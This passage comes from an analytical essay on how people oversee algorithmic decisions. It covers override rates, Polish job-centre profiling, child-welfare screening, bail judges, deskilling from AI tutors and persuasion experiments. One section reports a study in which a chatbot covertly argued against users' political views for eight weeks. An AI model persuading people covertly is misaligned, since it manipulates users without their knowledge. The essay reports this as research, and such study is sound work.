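"Can't" is a little too strong. In the experiments described earlier, people were poor at telling good advice from bad, but usually better than chance. Green's remedy doesn't depend on the stronger claim, because an agency can test its own staff. Suppose the office takes 200 past files on which the program would have been wrong 20 times, and gives them to caseworkers at their normal pace. The caseworkers correct 8 of the 20 wrong marks and overturn 9 of the 180 right ones. The program alone would have got 180 files right, but with the caseworkers overseeing it, the total is 179. The office would know before signing the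 contract that this form of oversight doesn't reduce errors.

The pace of work during the test matters, since a vendor could pass with rested staff and ten files each. A failed test doesn't prove that the office should stop using the program, because unaided caseworkers make mistakes too. To compare the two, the office would need to have unaided caseworkers decide the same files.

### How reviewers turn into box-checkers

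Oversight that works at first may also fail later. Sarma argues that no optimiser can be bound by a norm, so she thinks people must uphold norms alone. In her account, AI produces output faster than people did, so managers raise the number of files each reviewer must clear. Reviewers no longer have time to judge the substance and instead check for expected features, such as a reason in the right format. Work flows smoothly, so managers raise the quota again. Better programs make this worse, she argues, because their output looks more authoritative and people watch a reliable machine less closely.

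A simple model shows why managers might not notice when staff approve a program's marks without checking them. Suppose the program marks 5% of files wrongly and a caseworker has 400 minutes a day to check its marks. Reading a file properly takes her ten minutes and always reveals the error if the mark is wrong. She can read 40 files a day, and she approves the remaining marks unread.

| Daily quota | Files she reads | Wrong marks | Wrong marks she catches | Wrong marks she misses | Override rate |
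|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5% |
| 80 | 40 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.5% |
| 160 | 40 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 1.25% |

Her manager sees four times the output and an override rate a quarter as high, and might conclude that the program has improved.

Sarma believes a reviewer who stops exercising judgement can eventually lose the ability, although an organisation can restore it by changing the conditions of work. She thinks managers started the decline by squeezing out time for reflection, and AI removes what was left. She would spend the time AI saves on checking, under the four constraints on deployment outlined earlier. The table shows how each constraint could fail in practice.

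| Constraint | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Verify every consequential output | Staff confirm only that the file contains a reason |
| Give the program no authority | Staff with long queues defer to it anyway |
| Make the interface look like an instrument | Staff treat a bare number as more objective than a sentence |
| Preserve human expertise | Trainees spend their days approving marks |

The constraint on authority would rule out the tie-breaker scheme described earlier, in which the machine has one of three votes and its agreement with a single caseworker settles a file. Sarma's reason is that a human colleague can suspend judgement when unsure and the machine can't. An office might reasonably accept the scheme anyway if it produced fewer false accusations.

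Verification is the constraint that takes the most time. If staff must read for ten minutes to check each mark, the program saves no reading time, and the office gains only a second opinion or a better order of work. That may be why Sarma limits the rule to consequential outputs. Under that limit, the office could check "clear" marks lightly and have staff read the file before it stops any payment.

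Sarma's argument is theoretical and offers no workplace data for the loop. Some of the best available evidence comes from a much simpler program.

### Polish job centres

In 2014, Poland's public employment service began using software to sort unemployed people into three "profiles", which determined the help they could apply for. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the software scored the answers to 24 questions. It filled in eight from existing records. A counsellor asked the rest in an interview and, for each, chose the closest of several preset answers that the unemployed person couldn't see. About a third of people were put in the third profile, which in practice usually meant they got no help.

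Counsellors could change the profile. According to the ministry's figures, 49.3% of them had done so at least once, so many knew how. But they had changed only 0.58% of all profiles.

The software made changing a profile harder than accepting it. To change a profile, a counsellor had to type a justification that the ministry could inspect, and an on-screen warning reminded her that the system registered every change. Accepting it involved neither. Counsellors were also short of time. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and the average interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each required question. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but they also feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

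The rate was low despite widespread dissatisfaction with the tool. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. They had good grounds for their criticism, as Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) found in *Are the algorithms misleading?* The data on unemployed people were unreliable, and the designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of to the results of their analyses.

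Counsellors still used their judgement, but often covertly. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, report that staff who were critical of the algorithm worked around it without openly correcting it. For example, the preset obstacles to finding a job didn't include homelessness, so one counsellor would tick "too much competition" if she thought the real problem was the lack of an address. Some made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. This kind of workaround may deny somebody help, and it leaves no override for a manager to review.

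The Polish case supports one part of Sarma's loop, since staff with very little time rarely corrected a poor tool. It doesn't show the rest, because the job centres were short of staff before the software arrived, and these accounts don't describe managers raising quotas because the checks were going smoothly. The workarounds also fit poorly with her account of reviewers losing the capacity to judge, since the counsellors kept using their judgement but stopped doing so openly.

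*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), a more recent paper on the same tool, sorts the influences on oversight into four kinds: policy, organisation, professional role and technology. If that is right, an office that only redesigns the screen or only trains its staff will leave most of these influences unchanged.

### What an override rate leaves out

Anybody who heard only that Polish counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles might have concluded that the tool was excellent. Let q be the share of marks that are wrong, h the share of wrong marks that staff override and f the share of right marks that they override. Then

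override rate = q·h + (1 − q)·f

One number can't reveal three unknowns. The table shows three invented offices that each override 58 marks in 10,000.

| | Wrong marks from the program | Wrong marks overridden | Right marks overridden | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good program, alert staff | 60 | 58 | 0 | 2 |
| Poor program, cowed staff | 2,000 | 58 | 0 | 1,942 |
| Poor program, overrides at random | 2,000 | 12 | 46 | 2,034 |

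A high override rate is just as ambiguous, because staff who override 30% of marks may be protecting claimants from a bad program or ignoring a good one.

With only two possible answers, overriding improves accuracy if more than half of the overrides are right. This requires q·h to be greater than (1 − q)·f, where q is the share of files the program gets wrong, h is the share of its wrong marks that staff override, and f is the share of its correct marks that they override. The condition becomes harder to meet as programs improve. If the program is wrong on 5% of files, staff must be 19 times as likely to override a wrong mark as a right one to break even. Staff who caught 60% of its errors and overturned 3% of its correct marks would fix 3 files in every 100 and spoil 2.85.

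However, accuracy counts a false accusation and a missed fraud as equally bad. If the office thinks a false accusation is nine times as bad, changing a mark from "suspicious" to "clear" is worthwhile whenever the claimant has more than a one in ten chance of being honest. The policy could then be sensible even if most of these overrides cleared fraudulent claimants.

To find out how useful its overrides are, the office would have to sample cases where staff accepted the mark as well as cases where they changed it, and give both to a reader who had seen neither the mark nor the decision. In the second invented office, 58 overrides would all look excellent, but a sample of 200 accepted marks would contain about 39 errors.

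### When officials are right to overrule

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provide some of the best evidence that staff can catch a machine's mistakes. They decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate, with the help of a program that scores each report from 1 to 20 using public records. A technical fault once made the program display wrong scores for some reports. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared screeners' decisions with both the scores they saw and the scores they should have seen.

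The program influenced the screeners, but they were less likely to follow it when its score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. They also knew what the caller had said, which wasn't in the score. That may explain why they did better than people in laboratory experiments, who are usually given the same evidence as the machine. Screeners still followed some of the wrong scores, though.

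*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a later study of the same office by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, analysed four years of decisions. With the screeners deciding, the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose reports the county investigated was 9 percentage points. It would have been 20 points if the county had followed the program alone. The screeners' effect on accuracy was less clear, partly because it depends on which outcome is measured.

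American bail judges did much worse. Many of them see an algorithm's recommendation before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial, and they can override it. It is hard to tell whether an override was right, because a defendant who stays in jail has no opportunity to miss a court date. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang got around this by using the fact that similar defendants come before stricter or more lenient judges more or less by chance. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges made overrides that were no better than random.

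The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues suggest that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and reacted less to striking events. This is consistent with the Allegheny result, where screeners also contributed something the algorithm did not.

It would be safer for an office to have a second person check the overrides of caseworkers with weak records than to let only its best caseworkers overrule the program, as the bail study might lead it to do. The office could also ask the good ones what they look for. Identifying the best caseworkers takes many cases. If a caseworker has overridden ten marks and was right on six, her true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. A ban would also stop a caseworker with a weak record from overruling the program on the one file where she knows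 the claimant's employer.

### Procedures for disagreeing

An override settles only one file. A caseworker who thinks the program is wrong about shift workers in general needs a way to make the institution answer her. The table lists five procedures the office could adopt.

| Procedure | What goes in | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to stop | An instruction to hold every letter that rests on the program's marks | The manager, before anyone restarts the program |
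| Second reader | The file, without the mark or the first reader's answer | A colleague, who decides the case |
| Recorded reasons | A short reason for accepting or overriding a mark | The team that maintains the program |
| Protected report | An account of a fault, with the sender's identity removed before it circulates | Somebody outside her line of management |
| Published minority opinion | The reasons of officials who lost a vote | Whoever next reviews the rule |

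People with the authority to stop may not use it, even when the rules require them to. When a plane comes in too fast or too high, airline rules tell the pilots to break off the landing and try again, and many airlines promise not to blame them for doing so. The Flight Safety Foundation, which campaigns for safer flying, reported in 2017 that crews broke off only about 3% of such approaches. This figure shows reluctance in a way that an ordinary override rate doesn't, because it counts only cases in which the rules called for a stop. Most of the other planes landed safely, which may have taught crews to treat the rule as optional. Caseworkers would get even less feedback, because an honest claimant who gives up never comes back to tell them about the mistake. An automatic trigger would take some of the burden off individual caseworkers. For example, the office could suspend the program whenever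 a weekly sample contained more than a set number of wrong marks.

The main evidence for a second reader is still the simulation of the tie-breaker scheme, in which the gains depended on each person judging alone. The AI Act's double check on biometric matches provides less independence, because both verifiers know that the system has declared a match, and a resemblance strong enough to cause the system's error may mislead them both. If each verifier would accept a false match 60% of the time, two fully independent verifiers would let 36% through, while two who always made the same mistake would let 60% through.

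Polish job centres had a reasonable form for recording reasons, but only staff who disagreed with the machine had to fill it in, so disagreeing took extra work. Asking for reasons on a random sample of all decisions instead would make accepting a mark take as much effort as changing it. According to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), a report on human oversight of automated decisions by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) recommends that operators have the authority to act independently without fear of repercussions, and access to all the information they need to evaluate a decision.

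Staff can be penalised for overruling the machine without any formal discipline. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, asks whether people can refuse or redesign a workflow "without hidden penalty". If an override takes 15 minutes and a routine approval five, each override puts the caseworker two files behind. A manager who ranked staff by files cleared would therefore be penalising overrides, even without criticising anyone for them. The office could fix this by leaving overridden files out of the quota. Some staff might then override to gain time, but checking a sample of overrides would limit that.

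Protected reporting also has a long record in aviation. Since 1976, American pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to send accounts of unsafe events to NASA, which removes their names. NASA can't punish anyone. The Federal Aviation Administration can, but it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days, with exceptions for crimes and accidents. NASA's analysts alert whoever could fix the hazard. Flying has become much safer since 1976 for many reasons, so it's unclear how much the reports contributed. Voluntary reports also can't show how common a fault is, but they can reveal a fault that no single crew would have recognised as a pattern.

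Under this system, nobody who receives an alert has to act on it. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, by contrast, bans retaliation and requires organisations to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. But it only covers breaches of certain EU laws, so a caseworker who thinks the program works badly may not be protected. The council could still promise to respond to her concerns by the same deadlines.

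Courts have the oldest tradition of publishing minority opinions. In 1940, the US Supreme Court ruled by eight to one that schools could compel pupils to salute the flag. Justice Harlan Stone published a dissent, and in 1943 the Court reversed itself by six to three. Three justices who had joined the majority changed their minds, and the Court had new members, so the dissent doesn't fully explain the reversal, but it provided a worked-out argument when the question returned. A benefit office could also publish dissents when a panel votes on how to treat irregular working hours. Publication is riskier for a junior official than for a judge with life tenure, so the official should be able to withhold her name.

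All five procedures assume that the office will keep using the program. The anthropologist Sareeta Amrute objects to that assumption in *Can an algorithmic system produce dissent?*, arguing that accountability procedures limit people to accepting, adjusting or refusing a system that is already running, and leave out the question of who decided which harms should count. More than a dozen North American cities, including San Francisco, refused one such technology by banning facial recognition, mostly for government use.

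The Polish profiling tool ended in a similar way. Campaigners went to court to get its scoring rules, the state audit office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and the Human Rights Commissioner challenged it in the Constitutional Court. The court ruled in 2018 that parliament should have set out in law which data the tool could use, and the government decided to abolish the system by December 2019. Job centres' views of the tool became public through the government's evaluation, which asked them directly. An office could ask its staff the same question anonymously every year and publish the answers with a reply from whoever bought the program.

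## Independent judgement after weeks and months of use

Caseworkers who have the power to overrule a program may still lose the ability to tell when they should. When the program arrives, a caseworker can compare its marks with what she has learned from ten years of reading files without it. After two years of mostly approving its marks, she may be a worse judge of them. A trainee who joined in the meantime may never have read a file unaided.

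Most of the experiments on advice described so far can't settle this, because they lasted a single session and so show how people use the skills they already have. Her results with the program can't settle it either. If she was right on 90% of files with the program's help in its first month, and is still right on 90% two years later, her own skill may be intact, or it may have declined while the program improved. To find out, the office would have to have her work on new files without the program for a while.

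### Fifteen minutes with an assistant

In the simplest version of this test, researchers randomly assign people to practise with or without AI, then give both groups the same problems with no AI. Grace Liu, Brian Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people for three such experiments, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. Two used fractions and one used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admission test. The AI group had GPT-5 in a panel beside the practice problems. In the fraction experiments, GPT-5 already had the solutions, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The panel then disappeared without warning for the last three problems.

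| Last three problems | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved, after losing the AI | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Solved, never had the AI | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Skipped, after losing the AI | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped, never had the AI | 11% | 7% | 1% |

People who had lost access to the AI solved significantly fewer problems in all three experiments. They also skipped more, though chance could explain that difference in the second fraction experiment. Even if they would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would account for only about half of the gap in problems solved in each experiment, and wrong answers would account for the rest.

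The first experiment probably exaggerates the loss. The researchers dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. Someone who couldn't do fractions could solve three by copying from the AI, but not by working alone. As a result, the researchers dropped 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, which left more weak solvers in the AI group. If everyone they dropped would have failed all three final problems, the solve rates for the full groups would be about 55% with AI and 54% without it.

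The second experiment fixed this by screening people on three easy problems before the AI appeared. The researchers then dropped similar shares of both groups, 11.7% and 12.9%, and a gap of six points remained. People without AI also had a panel, which showed solutions they had already seen, and they lost it when the others lost the AI. The gap therefore doesn't come merely from something disappearing from the screen.

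Grace Liu and colleagues also asked the AI group in this experiment how they had used the assistant. The 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group, who never had the AI. Asking for hints may not be what made the difference, because nobody was assigned to do it. The other 12%, who said they had not used the assistant, had practised alone much as the control group had, yet they solved 89% of the final problems, compared with the control group's 77%. That gap must come mostly from luck or from the kind of person who ignores an assistant, and the same things could explain the gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers. All the groups had done about equally well on three easy problems at the start, but problems that easy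 would hardly distinguish strong solvers from average ones.

These experiments measured what happened within minutes. Grace Liu and colleagues suggest that once a machine has finished such problems in seconds, working them out by hand feels harder than before, and that people who never struggle don't find out what they can do. But participants earned the same whatever they answered, so they lost no money by giving up. A caseworker whose mistake could leave somebody homeless might try harder. It is also unknown whether the effect lasts until the next morning or grows with daily use.

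### Experienced doctors after three months

Evidence over a longer period is scarce. Sánchez looked for studies of doctors' unaided skill after routine use of AI and found direct evidence in only one, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). Four centres in Poland had introduced software that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

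Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of six percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. However, nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, so a change in patient mix, a seasonal effect or a general trend could have caused some of it.

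Even if the fall is real, clinics shouldn't necessarily remove the software. In two randomised trials that Sánchez reviews, similar software raised detection by about 9 and 14 percentage points while it was running. A doctor who gains that much with the software and loses six points without it would find more adenomas overall if she had it for more than about 30% to 40% of her patients. This is a rough estimate because the figures come from different clinics. Doctors also need their unaided skill when the software is running, to notice the growths it misses.

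Sánchez proposes regular audits of unaided competence but notes that nobody has validated them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75%, a benefit office would need about 1,100 unaided decisions from before the program arrived and 1,100 from after. Twenty caseworkers could supply them by judging 55 files each in each period. The audit could show that the office as a whole was losing skill, but not which caseworkers were. The office should also give the program to half of its teams six months before the others, to distinguish lost skill from harder claims, which would lower accuracy in both halves.

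### Tutors that helped and tutors that hurt

Students, like trainees, need to gain skills they don't yet have. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised maths with an ordinary version of GPT-4, with a version instructed to give hints without the answer, or with no AI. The ordinary version raised practice scores by 48% and the hinting version by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the hinting version did about as well as that group.

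Unlike in the fractions experiment, the researchers here assigned hints and answers at random, so the result is better evidence that hints protect people. Practice scores were also a poor guide to learning, since the hinting version more than doubled them but its users had no advantage in the exam.

Three larger trials reported in 2026 had mixed results. Google DeepMind tested its Gemini tutor for eight weeks in teacher-led sessions in Sierra Leone and reported that students gained more than a typical year's progress in maths. At the University of Maryland, Jing Liu, Tracy Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, randomly assigned 30 instructors to teach with or without a GPT-4o tutor on the course website. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*,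 let instructors build AI tools for their own classes, which had 7,200 students in all. The last column of the table shows each effect as the position an average student would reach among 100 students taught without the tool.

| Trial | What the researchers measured | Effect in standard deviations | Average student, from 50th of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Maths scores | +0.26 | Up to about 60th |
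| Maryland | Final grades, in sections of the same course | −0.37 | Down to about 36th |
| 19 universities | Exams taken without AI | +0.32 | Up to about 63rd |

One obvious difference is whether students used the tutor. According to Playtech's *AI la facultate*, a Romanian press report on the Maryland trial, only 14.63% of the students with access opened it, and about 40% of those opened it only once. The average grade in the same-course comparison fell by 4.12 points out of 100. If the tutor harmed only the students who opened it, and the same share opened it in those courses, their grades must have fallen by about 28 points on average, which is hard to believe.

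Part of the loss therefore probably has another cause. Students who heard that the course had an AI tutor may have felt free to use ChatGPT for their work, or the instructors in the two groups may have differed by chance, a real risk with only 30 instructors. Participation on the course website fell by 0.90 standard deviations, but this could partly reflect how many quizzes and discussions each instructor set. Across all the courses, including those without an exact match, the fall in grades was smaller and not statistically significant at the usual level. Although the trial is good evidence that offering a tutor can fail, it is weak evidence that using one damages skill.

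Few students used the Maryland tutor, and about 74% of their requests were for information, explanations or solutions. Another 11% were for practice or test preparation, and 0.7% were for feedback on their own work. By contrast, most instructors in Li and colleagues' trial made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer. This fits the result from the Turkish school, but the instructors also built many other things, such as simulations and role-play exercises. Li and colleagues say their trial was too small to show which designs worked. The size of the gain is also uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.59.

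The teacher's role may also matter. *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (Langreo, 2026) describes a Stanford research brief in which 40% to 47% of students working alone never used the AI platform. But the brief also concludes that adding human oversight improves engagement and not achievement, so a teacher's presence can't fully explain the Sierra Leone results. The strongest results in the brief came from AI tools that help human tutors.

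Unrestricted access doesn't always hurt learning, either. 190researchblog's *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* describes a laboratory experiment by Fischer, Rau and Rilke, in which 334 university students prepared for an economics exam with either a textbook alone or a textbook and a GPT-4 tutor. The tutor improved learning, and students didn't read less. The exam carried a reward, which may have given them a reason to understand the answers, not just collect them. Grace Liu and colleagues' participants had no such reason. This explanation is a guess, but an office could easily act on it by telling trainees from the start that they will have to judge files without the program.

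### Opinions after eight weeks

Views on taxes or trade can't be marked against an answer key as a maths exam can, so researchers have measured how far AI moves them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. The second used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

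Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments requiring people to talk to a persuasive chatbot probably overstate the danger to democracy, because nobody can force people into that conversation in ordinary life.

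I don't think the one-point result is a sign that people resist persuasion. In the open conversation, people in the same experiment readily shifted their views when a chatbot argued with them at length.

The covert chatbot could argue only when the policy came up. Its effect may have been small because people seldom discussed the policy with it, or because they hardly noticed an argument made during a conversation about something else.

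Some of the effect of an open conversation also lasts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later. If the same share of the 21-point shift lasted, about eight points would remain, far more than eight weeks of covert argument achieved. People start such conversations themselves whenever they ask a chatbot what to think about a policy.

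Changing one's mind after a conversation isn't a failure of judgement if the arguments were good. *Just the Facts* (2026) compared several versions of an AI that discussed conspiracy theories with people who believed them. A version that gave facts and counterarguments without trying to persuade lowered belief by 11.6 points, about as much as the standard persuasive version. A version told to persuade without evidence did far worse. So people were responding to the content, not just to a fluent, insistent manner.

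However, they may have had little chance to check that content. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than world championship debaters and professional canvassers, and attributed its advantage to the speed at which it supplies information. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. Researchers would need to vary whether the AI's claims are true, as Shaw and Nave did with puzzle answers, to find out whether people weigh the information or merely yield to it. People with good judgement should be persuaded much less by false claims.

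According to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a brief lesson makes people harder to persuade. Such warnings help against a dishonest chatbot, but someone who has become suspicious of every argument will also reject sound ones.

### Which skills are worth keeping

People have given up many skills without harm, such as working with logarithm tables. Yao asks which skills would still matter if AI carried out every task perfectly. Even then, somebody would have to decide what the task was for, give reasons for the result to the people it affects, and hear their objections. People would also need to be able to refuse the system or revise how they use it. Yao treats refusal and revision as a single capacity, because a refusal achieves little if nobody can do the work another way. If no caseworker in a benefit office can read a file unaided,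 the office can't really stop using the system, because payments would stop too.

Yao calls the loss of such abilities capacity dissolution, and warns that it can happen while results improve. The letters get clearer and the decisions quicker, and staff discover the loss only when a claimant asks for a reason and nobody can give one. Yao would have an institution ask, before it introduces a system, what people will stop learning if the system works. It would also record who needs the ability, how they will keep practising it, and what sign of decline would trigger a review.

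A routine deserves protection from AI only if it gives people a real chance to exercise an ability that matters. Otherwise AI should take it over, because difficulty has no value in itself. Without this test, protection could preserve old routines for their own sake. People in any profession can say that its traditional drudgery builds character, and staff who spent years adding up payslips may sincerely believe that trainees should too. Yao accepts this danger, and notes that requiring people to do every step unaided can penalise those with disabilities or less preparation.

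That is a sensible rule, but it is hard to apply because nobody can tell what a routine task teaches just by looking at it. Adding up payslips, which seems easy to hand to a machine, may be how a trainee learns what an ordinary month looks like for a shift worker, and that knowledge later helps her recognise an honest claim that looks odd. Grace Liu and colleagues make a similar point about fractions, which a calculator can do but students need before they can learn algebra.

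The office could settle some of these arguments with the same test. For three months, half of its trainees would add up payslips by hand while the program did it for the other half. All of them would then judge the same files without help. If the two groups did equally well, the office could drop the routine. It would probably have to include trainees from other councils to get a clear result.

If the routine turned out to matter, the office wouldn't have to keep it for everyone forever. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026) reports discussions in which researchers and educators suggested limiting what AI does at first and expanding its role as learners gain skill and confidence. A trainee might read her first few hundred files without marks. Experienced staff could work without the program one day a month, which would cut their time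 with it by about 5%, and their decisions on those days would supply the unaided files the audit needs.
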